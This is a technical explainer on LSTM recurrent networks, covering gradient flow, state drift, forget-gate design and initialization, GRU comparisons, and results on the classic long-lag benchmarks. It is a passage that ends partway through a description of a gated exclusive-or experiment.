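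Kanuparthi, Arpit and colleagues (2018) studied that case in *h-detach*. The contributions through the hidden state contain products of recurrent weights, and the number of weights in a product can grow with the lag. If the weights are large, these contributions can far exceed the one that travels through the cell state. To counter this, they blocked the error through the hidden state at randomly chosen steps, which in effect restores part of the 1997 truncation.

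They tested random blocking on a copying task, in which the network reads ten symbols, waits, and then reproduces them in order. With a delay of 300 steps, ordinary full-gradient training reached about 82% accuracy at best, and many runs did much worse. Random blocking raised accuracy to about 100%. For networks trained at a delay of 100 and tested at 200, blocking with a probability of 0.25 raised accuracy from 65% to 91%.

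Kanuparthi and colleagues also ran the reverse test, and the result supports this explanation. When they blocked the error through the cell state instead of the hidden state, the copying task at a delay of 100 remained unsolved after 500 passes through the training data, whereas ordinary training usually solved it in about 150. The cell state therefore carries much of the long-range signal, as the 1997 design intended. However, blocking the hidden-state route did not improve language modelling, so the full gradient does not hinder training on every task.

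These results differ from the 1997 finding that truncation had no significant effect. The size of the weights may explain this. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber observed that errors faded outside the carousel, so those errors could not overwhelm other error signals.

Another option is to remove the extra routes from the network. *Were RNNs All We Needed?* (Feng, Tung and colleagues, 2024) computes the gates and the cell input from the current input alone. In this simplified cell, called minLSTM, a change in the old state can reach the new one only through the forget gate, so the full derivative is exactly that gate's value and needs no truncation. However, the gates can no longer respond to what the cell already holds. Feng and colleagues reply that stacking several layers can make up for this. Fan and colleagues add that the error in such a cell still shrinks exponentially when the gate values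 stay below 1, so training must still find gate values that preserve it.

### State drift

The carousel adds up whatever passes the input gate. If the inputs are mostly positive or mostly negative, the state drifts away from zero within a single sequence. The stored value then becomes unreliable, and the slope h′(s), which scales every error entering the cell, becomes so small that the gradient vanishes again. The slope is 0.5 at a state of 0 and 0.26 at 1.71, but only 0.013 at 5 and 0.00009 at 10.

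An untrained cell can reach such values quickly. With the input gate at 0.5 and an average g of 0.2, the state rises by 0.1 per step and reaches 10 after 100 steps. Replacing h with the identity function would keep the slope at 1, but then nothing would limit the cell's output.

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber instead gave the input gate a negative bias at the start of training. A bias of −3 sets the gate to about 0.05, so the same inputs move the state only to 0.95 in 100 steps, where h′ is still 0.40. The bias also weakens errors that leave through the cell input, because the gate scales them too. An error that enters the cell and leaves this way is scaled by the product of h′ and the gate, which is 0.019 with the bias and 0.000045 without it, so the error is still over 400 times stronger with the bias.

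Hochreiter and Schmidhuber tested the remedy on a task in which the network had to store exact real numbers, for at least 500 steps in the longest version. To make drift more likely, they gave every unit except the inputs a bias weight. They set the initial biases of the two input gates to −3 and −6. They found no significant harmful drift, and the precise initial values hardly mattered. The remedy applies to the start of training and to sequences with a reset between them. On an endless stream the state can keep growing, so Gers, Schmidhuber and Cummins later added the forget gate.

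### Cells misused as bias units

Early in training, a network can often reduce its error without remembering anything. It may then use a memory cell as a bias unit, whose constant output only shifts the total inputs of other units. Training may take a long time to free the cell to store information. Capacity is also wasted when two cells store the same information.

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber used two remedies. In the simpler versions of the naming task, they added the memory cell and its input gate only after the error had stopped falling, when the rest of the network had learned what it could without memory. In other experiments, they gave the output gates negative biases. For a benchmark with three cells, the biases were −2, −4 and −6, which correspond to gate values of 0.12, 0.018 and 0.0025. The cells therefore produced almost no output at first, and those with more negative biases came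 into use later.

### When a cell can do without an output gate

The output gate is not always necessary. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber left it out in the first two versions of the naming task, where each symbol had its own output unit. Training can then set the weights to zero between the cell and every output that doesn't need it. The outputs for x and y do need the cell, but another signal can control when they respond. In the first version, the middle is a fixed list, so its last symbol marks the end of the middle.

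For example, the output unit for x could have a bias of −8, a weight that contributes 3 when the cell holds x and −3 when it holds y, and a weight of 8 from that last symbol. During the rest of the middle, its total input is at most −5 and its output stays below 0.01. At the end, its total input is 3 if the sequence began with x and −3 if it began with y, so its output is 0.95 or 0.05, respectively.

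This works less well when each output unit helps code several answers, because no weight from the cell can safely be zero. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber found that such distributed codes typically require output gates. The gates can help even when every symbol has its own output unit. In the Reber grammar, T and P appear both in the inner string and as the symbol to remember, and without output gates the networks did not learn quickly.

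Greff and colleagues later tested the output gate on real data, using an LSTM with a forget gate and the full gradient. They ran 200 trials for each design on each task and compared the best tenth. Removing either the output gate or the input gate significantly worsened speech and handwriting recognition but had no significant effect on predicting the notes of Bach chorales. Removing the output function h significantly worsened results on all three tasks. Greff and colleagues suspect that without h, an unbounded cell state spreads through the network and makes learning unstable.

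Neither the gated recurrent unit (GRU), a simplified relative of LSTM, nor minLSTM has an output gate. Both pass the stored value to other units at every step, so only other parts of the network can control when it is used.

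## The forget gate and how long a cell retains a value

The 1997 experiments reset the cell state to zero before each new sequence. A continuous stream, such as sensor readings, has no marked ends at which to reset the state. Gers, Schmidhuber and Cummins (2000), in *Learning to Forget*, showed that the 1997 cell breaks down on such streams because its state can grow without limit. They added a third gate, the forget gate, which lets a cell learn to clear its own state.

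### Why the state grows

In the embedded Reber grammar, the network must remember whether the second symbol of each string was T or P. Suppose a cell adds 1.71 to its state for T and subtracts 1.71 for P, as in the earlier example with x and y, with no reset between strings. If the first string has T and the second has P, the state goes from 1.71 to 0, which indicates neither letter. After three strings with T, the state is 5.13, and a P in the fourth string only lowers it to 3.42, which still indicates T.

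With random letters, the typical size of the state after 100 strings is 1.71 × √100, or about 17. The output function h is then within a millionth of its limit whichever letter comes next, so the cell outputs the same value for T and P. The slope h′ is about 7 × 10^−8, so almost no error reaches the cell to correct it.

A network could in principle clear the 1997 cell by adding the negative of the stored value at the end of each string. But the two values would have to cancel exactly, because any remainder would stay in the cell and add to the remainder from the next string.

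Gers and colleagues considered simpler ways than a forget gate to keep the cell state from growing. Resetting the state from outside works only if someone knows where each sequence ends. Weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly during training, produced networks whose states were especially likely to grow. One likely reason is that a gate with small weights stays near 0.5 and admits about half of every irrelevant input. Smaller weights can also slow the growth, but the state can still grow because it is a running sum.

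They also tried multiplying the state by a fixed 0.9 at every step, much as Mozer's units do. A fixed factor shrinks a letter the network still needs as quickly as one it has already used. If a new letter arrives every 12 steps, a factor of 0.9 leaves each letter at 28% of its size when the next one arrives. A factor of 0.99 leaves it at 89%, but earlier letters fade just as slowly, and what is left of them typically adds up to 1.9 times the size of a new letter.

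### The three-gate LSTM

The forget gate replaces the carousel's fixed weight of 1 with a value between 0 and 1 that the network computes afresh at every step. Modern notation writes c for the cell state, which the 1997 paper called s, and h for the hidden state, the gated output. The three-gate LSTM is then:

i(t) = σ(W_i x(t) + U_i h(t−1) + b_i)

f(t) = σ(W_f x(t) + U_f h(t−1) + b_f)

o(t) = σ(W_o x(t) + U_o h(t−1) + b_o)

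c̃(t) = tanh(W_c x(t) + U_c h(t−1) + b_c)

c(t) = f(t) × c(t−1) + i(t) × c̃(t)

h(t) = o(t) × tanh(c(t))

The first three lines compute the input, forget and output gates. The fourth computes the candidate c̃, the new content the cell could store. Each of these symbols is a list with one entry per cell, and the products multiply matching entries. Setting f to 1 at every step is equivalent to having no forget gate, as *A Critical Review of Recurrent Neural Networks for Sequence Learning* (2015) notes.

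The three gates and the candidate each have their own weights, so an LSTM layer has four times as many as a simple recurrent layer of the same size. With 101 inputs and 10 cells, it has 4,480 weights and biases instead of 1,120.

The next table follows one cell through the end of a string with T and the start of a string with P. The input gate opens to 0.95 for the letter to be stored, the candidate is 0.95 for T and −0.95 for P, and nothing else enters the cell.

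| Event | Forget gate | Amount written | Cell state afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| T arrives in an empty cell | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Ten further symbols | 0.99 at each step | 0 | 0.81 |
| E ends the string | 0.02 | 0 | 0.016 |
| B opens the next string | 0.99 | 0 | 0.016 |
| P arrives | 0.99 | −0.90 | −0.88 |

Without the forget gate, the last state would have been 0.

The cell state and the hidden state can differ widely. When the cell state is 0.81, an output gate of 0.02 gives a hidden state of 0.013, and a gate of 0.95 gives 0.64. The rest of the network receives only the hidden state, but both states pass to the next time step, so a layer of n cells carries 2n numbers forward. Jozefowicz, Zaremba and Sutskever (2015), in *An Empirical Exploration of Recurrent Network Architectures*, describe the cell state as slow because it preserves information, and the hidden state as fast because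 it supports decisions over short periods.

In 2000, Gers and Schmidhuber also introduced peephole connections, which feed the cell state directly to the gates. This lets a gate respond to a stored value even while the output gate is shut.

### The continual Reber test

Gers and colleagues tested the forget gate on a continual version of the embedded Reber grammar, an endless stream of strings with no reset between them. They trained 100 networks of each design and counted a network as perfect if it predicted ten streams of 100,000 symbols without an error.

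| Design | Perfect solutions |
|---|---|
| 1997 cell | 0% |
| 1997 cell with the state multiplied by 0.9 at each step | 0% |
| Forget gate | 18% |
| Forget gate and a falling learning rate | 62% |
| 1997 cell with outside resets | 74% |

Nearly all networks with the 1997 cell failed early, after 37 symbols on average. Networks with a forget gate could solve the task, but most solved it perfectly only when the learning rate also decreased during training. Even then, a smaller share of them succeeded perfectly than of networks with 1997 cells that were reset from outside, so having to learn when to reset makes the task harder.

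A small reimplementation from 2026, cybertronai's *continual-embedded-reber*, used an easier criterion and found a clearer difference between networks with and without a forget gate. It trained 12-cell networks of each type, using five random seeds per type, and tested them on a fresh stream of 60 strings (roughly 750 symbols). With the forget gate, the networks predicted the remembered letter correctly in 99.7% of strings on average, and the worst seed reached 98.3%. Without it, the average was 55%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

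Networks without a forget gate still learned the local grammar. In the run that cybertronai reports in detail, 95% of their predictions were symbols the grammar allowed, so a developer who looked only at that figure could miss the failure. The overall size of the cell states late in the stream was 295 without the gate and 28.5 with it. The forget gates of several cells dropped almost to 0 at the end of each string, which reset those cells, while the average over all cells stayed around 0.7 because the others kept their states.

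The reimplementation differs from the original in its training method, number of cells and use of clipping, so its percentages can't be compared directly with those from 2000. But it shows that a modern training method doesn't fix the 1997 cell's failure on a continuing stream.

Unbounded growth also affects newer designs. *LSTM-UT and Bounded Gated Memory for Looped Transformers* (2026) adds an LSTM-style cell to a transformer that applies the same layers repeatedly. The cell carries information from one repeat to the next. Without a forget gate, the average size of the cell's values reached 31 to 40 after 60 repeats, compared with 0.6 to 2.4 with one. By then, the other layers in the networks without the gate could read only a fixed pattern of signs from the cell. In another test, a small disturbance to the cell shrank over later repeats in every network with a forget gate and grew in every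 network without one.

### How much of a value remains

If nothing new enters the cell, its state after q steps is the old state multiplied by q gate values:

c(t) = f(t) × f(t−1) × … × f(t−q+1) × c(t−q)

An error signal passing directly back through the cell states is multiplied by the same product of forget gate values, so it fades at the same rate as the stored value. The carousel is constant only when the gate is exactly 1, which a sigmoid gate can approach but never reach. The product does not describe how errors change when they travel through the hidden state.

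| Forget gate | Gate's total | After 10 steps | After 100 steps | After 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.001 | 8 × 10^−31 | 9 × 10^−302 |
| 0.73 | 1 | 0.04 | 2 × 10^−14 | 9 × 10^−137 |
| 0.9 | 2.2 | 0.35 | 0.00003 | 2 × 10^−46 |
| 0.99 | 4.6 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.00004 |
| 0.999 | 6.9 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.37 |

A value falls to about 37% of its size after 1/(1 − f) steps, which is the cell's time constant. A gate at 0.99 gives 100 steps and one at 0.999 gives 1,000, so small differences in a gate near 1 greatly change how long the cell retains a value. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), a textbook, compares a gate near 1 to the shortcut in a residual network, which carries a signal past a layer unchanged.

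The average value of a forget gate can be misleading, because retention depends on the product of the gate's values across time steps. If a gate is at 0.999 for 99 steps and at 0.02 for one, its average is 0.989. A constant gate at that average would keep 34% of the stored value over 100 steps, but the varying gate keeps less than 2%. Fan and colleagues add that the average cannot show whether a cell preserves its state, because the input gate and the candidate also change the state.

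The forget gate limits how large a state can grow. If the forget and input gates stay constant and the candidate is at its maximum of 1, the state approaches i/(1 − f), which is 5 for a forget gate of 0.9 and an input gate of 0.5. Raising the forget gate to 0.999 raises the limit to 500, so a cell set to retain a value for a long time can still saturate if its input gate stays open.

Steady forgetting also does not protect a value from noise, so the input gate still has to keep noise out. In the earlier example of a linear unit exposed to noise, the sign was wrong in about 16% of cases after 100 steps. With a forget gate of 0.99, that figure rises to 29%, because the stored value is the oldest contribution and has shrunk the most.

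Jozefowicz and colleagues wrote that the gradient of an LSTM cannot vanish, and concluded that LSTMs do not store information with attractors. That conclusion follows from the 1994 theorem only if the forget gates stay at 1. Suppose a cell has a forget gate of 0.9 and uses its own output to write 0.1 towards its current sign at each step. It settles near 1 or −1 and returns there after a small disturbance, but the error signal on the direct path shrinks by 10% at every step. A three-gate cell can therefore store a bit either with an attractor, which resists noise but makes the error signal fade, or with a forget gate near 1, which preserves the error signal but relies on the input gate to keep noise out.

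### The starting value of the gate

With small random weights and no bias, the forget gate starts near 0.5. Jozefowicz and colleagues point out that this halves the error passed back through the cell at every time step, so the network may never learn a long dependency, even if it could store one. They suggest starting the forget gate's bias at 1 or 2, which sets the gate to about 0.73 or 0.88. Gers and colleagues had already recommended a positive bias, but Jozefowicz and colleagues found that many practitioners didn't know about it.

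A bias of 1 still gives a short memory. van der Westhuizen and Lasenby (2018), in *The unreasonable effectiveness of the forget gate*, illustrate this with images of handwritten digits that a network reads one pixel at a time. These images contain runs of 10 to 20 blank pixels. A forget gate at 0.73 keeps only 4% of the stored value over 10 pixels, while a gate at 0.9987 keeps 97% over 20.

Tallec and Ollivier (2018), in *Can recurrent neural networks warp time?*, derived a rule for choosing the bias. They began with a unit that at each step replaces a fraction α of its old value with new content and keeps the remaining 1 − α. If the input becomes ten times slower, for example because each symbol repeats ten times, the unit can follow the same pattern with α divided by ten. If the input slows down and speeds up unpredictably, no fixed α works, and the network must compute α from its input.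 This computed α acts as a gate, and 1/α is roughly the number of steps for which the unit retains its content.

They tested this with a network that had to recall the previous character of a random text. Units with a fixed, learned α solved the task perfectly when every character appeared the same number of times in a row, but only gated units did so when the number of repeats varied. Ungated recurrent networks did worse once the repeats stretched the text moderately.

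For a time lag of T steps, the argument calls for a forget gate near 1 − 1/T and an input gate near 1/T. If the longest expected lag is T_max, the rule, called chrono initialization, draws a number u for each cell at random between 1 and T_max − 1 and sets

b_f = ln u and b_i = −ln u

The forget gate then starts at u/(u + 1) if its other inputs average out to zero. For T_max = 1,000, if the u drawn for a cell is 9, the cell starts with a bias of 2.2, a gate value of 0.9 and a time constant of 10 steps. If u is 499, it starts with a bias of 6.2, a gate value of 0.998 and a time constant of 500 steps. About nine cells in ten start with a time constant above 100 steps, and the rest can handle shorter lags.

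Chrono initialization improved on a bias of 1 mostly in artificial tasks with long lags. Training converged seven times faster on the adding task, in which a network must sum two marked numbers from a list, when the list was 750 long. Networks also did much better at copying ten symbols after delays of 500 and 2,000 steps, but both initializations worked well when the delay varied up to 500 steps. Predicting the next character of Wikipedia text improved only from 1.38 to 1.37 bits per character. Tallec and Ollivier suspect that short dependencies dominate that task.

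van der Westhuizen and Lasenby confirmed the benefit on the copying and adding tasks but found a mixed result on images. When a network read digits row by row, chrono initialization prevented a collapse in training that had occurred in one of ten runs with the standard bias, but the final accuracy was lower. When the pixels came in a shuffled order, they saw no difference, whereas Tallec and Ollivier, with a larger network, had reported an improvement from 95.4% to 96.3%. Knowing the expected lag clearly helps when remembering over that lag is the main difficulty, and much less on ordinary data.

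The bias also influences how long a trained cell remembers. *Multi-timescale Representation Learning in LSTM Language Models* (2020) assigned a time constant to each of 1,150 cells by setting its forget gate bias. After training, the time constants estimated from the average gate values correlated strongly with the assigned ones. Without such assignments, training on text seems to produce mostly short memories. In an ordinary LSTM language model, more than 90% of the time constants were below 10 steps, although some reached about 150.

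*Time-Warping Recurrent Neural Networks for Transfer Learning* (2026) reviews two mathematical analyses of LSTM, by Can and colleagues and by Ohno and Kumagai. In both, the forget gate plays a dominant role in setting the time constant. Designers of newer recurrent models still start the forget gate with a positive bias. *Naju* (2026), a model with separate gates for keeping and writing, starts its forget gate with a bias of 5, which gives a time constant of about 150 steps, and its input gate with a bias of −2.

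### What happens when a gate is missing

Greff and colleagues measured the importance of each gate by removing it and retraining the network. They compared the standard LSTM with eight variants on speech, handwriting and Bach chorales, in a total of 5,400 training runs. Removing the forget gate significantly worsened the results on all three tasks, whereas removing the input or output gate did not worsen them on the chorales. These tasks consist of separate sequences, averaging about 300 steps for speech and 61 for the chorales, so a forget gate is useful even when the network does not have to process an endless stream. Removing the peephole connections made no significant difference.

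Jozefowicz and colleagues ran a similar comparison on other tasks. In one, a network read a sum or difference of two numbers, with irrelevant characters in between, and produced the result digit by digit. In another, it predicted the next character of artificial XML, where each closing tag must repeat the name of its opening tag. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions on both tasks. Its last column gives the largest networks' perplexity on English news text. Perplexity measures how poorly a network predicts the next word, so lower is better.

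| Design | Arithmetic | XML | Perplexity on text |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 89.2 | 42.5 | 81.4 |
| LSTM with a forget gate bias of 1 | 90.2 | 44.4 | 79.8 |
| LSTM without forget gate | 29.3 | 23.4 | 100.8 |
| LSTM without input gate | 75.1 | 41.4 | 85.1 |
| LSTM without output gate | 86.7 | 42.1 | 82.3 |
| Gated recurrent unit | 89.6 | 46.0 | 91.7 |
| Simple tanh network | 29.5 | 32.1 | 97.7 |

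Without its forget gate, the LSTM did no better at arithmetic than a simple tanh network, and it did worse on XML. Part of the reason may be that Jozefowicz and colleagues trained on segments of 35 steps and carried the state over between segments, so the cell had to process a long stream. In their large networks for language modelling, removing the forget gate raised perplexity more than removing any other gate, which does not support their conclusion that the forget gate matters little for that task.

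The extra bias of 1 improved all three results. The gains are small compared with the effect of removing the gate, but the bias requires no extra computation, and Jozefowicz and colleagues recommend it for every LSTM.

### Cells with coupled gates

A simpler cell can use one gate to control both how much old content it keeps and how much new content it writes. Greff and colleagues set the forget gate to 1 − i, where i is the input gate, and found no significant change in performance on any of their tasks.

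The gated recurrent unit (GRU), which Kyunghyun Cho and colleagues introduced in 2014, has this coupling built in. It has no separate cell state and updates its hidden state as follows:

z(t) = σ(W_z x(t) + U_z h(t−1) + b_z)

r(t) = σ(W_r x(t) + U_r h(t−1) + b_r)

h̃(t) = tanh(W_h x(t) + U_h (r(t) × h(t−1)) + b_h)

h(t) = z(t) × h(t−1) + (1 − z(t)) × h̃(t)

In a GRU, the update gate z acts as the forget gate and 1 − z acts as the input gate, though some texts swap these roles. The reset gate r controls how much of the old state goes into the new candidate. The new state is a weighted average of the old state and the candidate, which lies between −1 and 1, so a state that starts at zero always stays in that range. This prevents unbounded growth, and Greff and colleagues suggest this is why the GRU works without an output function.

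An LSTM can set its forget and input gates both near 1, keeping almost all of an old value while adding a new one to it. This lets a cell count events. A GRU's gates are coupled, so if it writes 90% of a new value, it keeps only 10% of the old one. *A Random-Matrix Criterion for Initializing Gated Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) points out that chrono initialization makes an LSTM's forget and input gates sum to 1 at the start of training, as they always do in a GRU. Training can then move the LSTM's sum away from 1.

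van der Westhuizen and Lasenby went further and kept only the forget gate, in a network they named JANET. It writes with strength 1 − f, or slightly more in a version they found to work better, and shows its cell state directly to other units. With half as many parameters as an LSTM, it reached 99.0% accuracy on handwritten digits, where the LSTM reached 98.5%. With shuffled pixels the figures were 92.5% and 91.0%, and on classifying heartbeats 89.4% and 87.4%. The single gate still controls writing, so the experiment doesn't show that a cell can do without input control. The network also lacks the output tanh, which may make it easier to train. van der Westhuizen and Lasenby themselves expected the LSTM to do better at predicting the next word.

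Separate gates may be more useful when a network has to replace what it has stored. *Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested agents that had to update their memory as new information arrived, and then varied the length of the tasks. Agents with an LSTM adapted to new lengths better than agents with a GRU, which did better than agents with an ungated recurrent network. The paper credits the LSTM's adaptive forgetting. But a GRU also adapts how much it forgets, so the LSTM's advantage may come from setting forgetting and writing independently.

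## How a network learns when to store and when to ignore

A memory cell can hold a value for hundreds of steps only if its gates respond to the inputs that matter and ignore the rest. Training has to find these gate settings, often from a single error at the end of each sequence. In 1997, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber showed that training can find them on several tasks in which every training sequence has a long lag. Later experiments found tasks on which training fails, and showed that other networks can solve the 1997 tasks without gates.

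### How an error opens or closes a gate

A small version of the naming task shows how training adjusts an input gate. A 1997 cell should end with a state of 1 if the sequence began with x and −1 if it began with y. Each sequence also contains one irrelevant symbol, the distractor. Early in training, the gate is at 0.5 for every symbol, and the cell input is 1 for x, −1 for y and 0.4 for the distractor. The error is the target minus the final state. The push on the gate at each step is this error times the cell input times the gate's slope, 0.25.

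| First symbol | Final state | Error | Push on the gate at the first symbol | Push on the gate at the distractor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.075 | 0.03 |
| y | −0.3 | −0.7 | 0.175 | −0.07 |

Training therefore opens the gate for x and y. For the distractor, the two pushes add up to −0.04, so the gate starts to close. The sum would be the same if the distractor's cell input were −0.4, because the error a distractor causes always has the opposite sign to its contribution.

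The carousel does not weaken the error, so the pushes would be the same if the first symbol came 1,000 steps before the end. If the cell's state faded, the push at the first symbol would fade too.

### The 1997 standard and the lag of 1,000 steps

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997) set two requirements for a test of long lags: every training sequence must have a long minimal lag, and random weight guessing must not solve the task quickly. In *Guessing Can Outperform Many Long Time Lag Algorithms* (1996), they had found that guessing quickly solves many published test problems. The 1997 tasks mostly rule out guessing because a solution needs either many weights or very precise ones.

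The naming task with a lag of 100 meets both requirements. LSTM solved it in every trial, and the sequence chunker solved it in a third of them. Backpropagation through time and real-time recurrent learning failed in every trial.

In the hardest version, which has random distractors and an end marker, a network counted as successful if both outputs stayed within 0.2 of their targets on 10,000 sequences in a row. When the number of different distractors grew in proportion to the lag, learning slowed only a little. LSTM needed 30,000 sequences at a lag of about 50 and 49,000 at a lag of about 1,000. With fewer different distractors at the longer lag, each one appeared more often, and learning took up to four times as long:

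| Different distractors | Average appearances of each per sequence | Training sequences needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 49,000 |
| 500 | 2 | 49,000 |
| 200 | 5 | 75,000 |
| 100 | 10 | 135,000 |
| 50 | 20 | 203,000 |

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber attribute the slowdown to frequent symbols, which make the weights oscillate. The lag itself therefore slowed learning less than the repeated interference during it did.

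Hochreiter and Schmidhuber admit that one of their benchmarks, the two-sequence problem, fails the second requirement, because guessing weights at random solves it faster than LSTM does. In this problem, only the start of a noisy sequence determines its class. With three informative numbers at the start, LSTM needed 27,380 sequences at a length of 100 and 446,850 at a length of 1,000. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber then made the problem harder by adding noise to the targets, so that the network had to learn their average values of 0.2 and 0.8. This requires precise weights, which random guessing rarely finds. LSTM still succeeded at a length of 100, but needed 269,650 sequences with three informative numbers and 565,640 with one.

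### Tasks with two inputs to store

In the adding problem, each step supplies a random number between −1 and 1 and a marker. At the end, the network must output the scaled sum of the two marked numbers. One is among the first ten numbers, the other is somewhere in the first half of the sequence, and their positions change from sequence to sequence. The input gate therefore has to respond to the marker regardless of the number beside it.

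| Minimal sequence length | Minimal lag | Training sequences needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 74,000 |
| 500 | 250 | 209,000 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 853,000 |

These are averages of ten trials with a network of 93 weights. At a length of 1,000, individual trials took between 370,000 and 2,020,000 sequences. After training, the networks' answers were off by more than 0.04 in at most 3 of 2,560 new sequences.

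A carousel already adds up its inputs, which might give LSTM an unfair advantage on sums, so Hochreiter and Schmidhuber asked for the product of the two numbers instead. With sequences of length 100, the network needed 482,000 training sequences to get about 95% of new cases right and 1,273,000 to get more than 99% right. LSTM can learn to multiply stored values, but much more slowly than it learns to add them.

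Another task tests memory for order. Two symbols, each either X or Y, appear among distractors in a sequence of 100 to 110 steps, and the network must identify which of the four ordered pairs appeared. A cell that adds 1 for X and subtracts 1 for Y ends at 0 for both XY and YX. The 1997 networks often solved this by feeding the cell's output back into its own input when the second symbol arrived. If this feedback adds half the old state, the cell ends at 0.5 for XY, −0.5 for YX, 2.5 for XX and −2.5 for YY, so each pair has a different value. Training took an average of 31,390 sequences with two symbols and 571,100 with three, which have eight possible orders.

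### Solving the tasks without gates

Recurrent networks without gates later solved versions of the same tasks. In *Learning Recurrent Neural Networks with Hessian-Free Optimization*, Martens and Sutskever (2011) trained these networks, with 100 units each, on sequences of 30 to 200 steps. Their method estimates how the error surface curves and takes large steps in directions where it curves little, where ordinary gradient descent makes little progress. They also penalized weight changes that would greatly alter the hidden activations. The networks learned the naming, adding, multiplication and order tasks, though training failed from some random starting weights.

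The method needed much more computation than LSTM. A run could process 50,000 batches of 1,000 sequences before Martens and Sutskever counted it as a failure. On more natural data, their networks also beat LSTMs of similar size, with an error of 22 against 35 for videos of bouncing balls and 22 against 41 for speech. However, they trained the LSTMs with ordinary gradient descent, so the comparison doesn't separate the effects of network design and training method.

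A much simpler method was enough for some of the tasks. In *On the importance of initialization and momentum in deep learning*, Sutskever, Martens and colleagues (2013) chose the starting weights carefully and used momentum, which carries part of each weight change over into the next. On the adding problem at a length of 80, the average error rate fell from 39% without momentum to 0.025% with the best setting. They drew the starting input weights at a scale of 0.001 for adding and multiplication, because larger ones let distractors overwrite the stored information. For tasks with few distractors, 0.1 worked better. Small input weights partly protect stored information as an input gate would, but the designer has to choose their scale for each task.

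Jaeger (2012), in *Long Short-Term Memory in Echo State Networks*, used echo state networks, whose recurrent weights are set randomly and not trained. Each unit replaced only a small fraction of its old value at each step, and linear regression found the output weights. These networks solved the adding problem at a minimal length of 10,000, ten times the longest in the 1997 paper, and the two-symbol order task at a length of 1,000. They had no failures in 100 trials on either task.

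Jaeger calls the naming task essentially trivial. His network for this task had no connections between units, and each unit replaced only a millionth of its value per step, so 99.9% of the first symbol's contribution remained after 1,000 steps. The final state was practically a sum of random patterns, one for each symbol read, and the output weights extracted the first symbol's pattern. The network was in effect a set of carousels without gates. It worked because each symbol had its own input channel, and Hochreiter and Schmidhuber had also expected carousels without gates to succeed under that condition.

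The adding result relies on almost perfect arithmetic. The output weights averaged 1.6 billion in size, so a disturbance of one billionth in a single unit would typically shift the answer by more than 1. Jaeger also adjusted the settings by hand, usually in under half an hour per task. One setting, the fraction of its value that each unit replaced at each step, ranged from a millionth for the naming task to the whole value for a task that required reproducing five bits in order.

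These results show that the 1997 tasks do not require gates. The remaining argument for gates is that they let a network learn from its data when to store an input, using gradient descent, which takes little computation. Jaeger, by contrast, had to choose a suitable rate of forgetting in advance. But LSTM also needed some manual choices. Martens and Sutskever point out that Hochreiter and Schmidhuber adjusted many settings for each problem, including the starting biases of the gates.

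### The exclusive-or of two distant inputs

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber expected truncated training to fail on the delayed exclusive-or, the task of reporting whether two distant bits differ. A cell can represent the answer easily, but learning to do so is difficult. If the cell adds 1 for one bit value and −1 for the other, it ends at 2 or −2 when the bits are equal and at 0 when they differ.

In the other two-input tasks, storing one input halves the squared error (the adding problem) or raises the chance of a correct guess from 25% to 50% (the order task). In the exclusive-or task, a network that has stored only one bit is still right only half the time. Write the bits as a and b, each 1 or −1, and the target as their product ab. Since a² = 1, a × ab equals b, which averages zero over the four equally likely pairs, so a alone is uncorrelated with the target. On average, training on the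 error does not push the network to store a until it has also learned to combine a with b.

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber also mentioned a task in which the network must report whether a sequence of 500 bits contains an odd number of 1s. Guessing the weights at random solves it quickly, but truncated LSTM with small starting weights does not.

Networks without gates can learn the exclusive-or of two bits. Martens and Sutskever included it among their tasks, though it was hard for their method too. Jaeger's fixed network solved it at a length of 1,000 with only 200 training sequences. *Black Box Lie Group Preconditioners for SGD* (2022) reports training a conventional network of 30 units on sequences of 64 steps. A method that rescaled each weight's gradient separately worked poorly, while one that also accounted for how weights interact succeeded reliably. The paper describes the task as equally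 hard for networks with and without gates.

### Why a forget gate may get no learning signal

An LSTM's gates are supposed to keep error signals from fading, but the gates themselves learn from error signals that pass through the same network. *The Homunculus in Deep Learning* (Fan, 2026), a master's thesis, traces this objection to a question Fan asked in a lecture. The title refers to a flawed theory of vision in which a little man in the head watches the images from the eyes, which doesn't explain how the little man sees. Similarly, saying that gates let a network learn across long time lags doesn't explain how the gates learn.

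Fan and colleagues answer with a short derivation. For an error E at the end of the sequence, the signal that reaches a forget gate at step t is

∂E/∂f(t) = ∂E/∂c(t) × c(t−1)

The first factor is the error signal at the cell state, which may have shrunk as it travelled back from the end of the sequence. If it is close to zero, so is the signal for the gate. The signal reaching the gate's weights is even smaller, because it is also multiplied by the slope of the sigmoid.

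The same weights compute the gate at every step, so signals from late steps, where the error is still strong, might seem to solve the problem. But by then the cell has lost most of the early input. Suppose a cell writes 1 at the first informative input, writes nothing else, and has the same forget gate value f for q steps. It ends with f^q. A small rise in the gate's bias changes this at the rate q × f^q × (1 − f), which already includes the contributions of all steps:

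| Forget gate | Effect of the bias at a lag of 5 | Effect of the bias at a lag of 99 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.08 | 8 × 10^−29 |
| 0.73 | 0.28 | 9 × 10^−13 |
| 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.0003 |
| 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.37 |

If the gate starts at 0.5, a lag of 99 steps produces almost no gradient to change it. A lag of 5 steps can raise it towards 0.9, and above that the 99-step lag also begins to affect it. Short examples could therefore teach a gate to hold values long enough for it to learn from long ones.

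### Learning with and without short examples

Fan and colleagues tested this idea with a version of exclusive-or that has two groups of informative symbols, 0 and 1 or 2 and 3. Each sequence contains two symbols from the same group, and the network must report which group it is and whether the symbols are equal, which gives four classes. All other positions hold random distractors, numbered 4 to 11.

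In a long example, the informative symbols are the first and last in the sequence. A network can identify the group from the last symbol without any memory, so it can still be right 50% of the time if it forgets the first. A short example has the same total length, but both informative symbols appear at random positions among the last ten. Fan and colleagues used 1,000 training sequences per class and trained 25 networks for each setting. They tested every network on long examples only.

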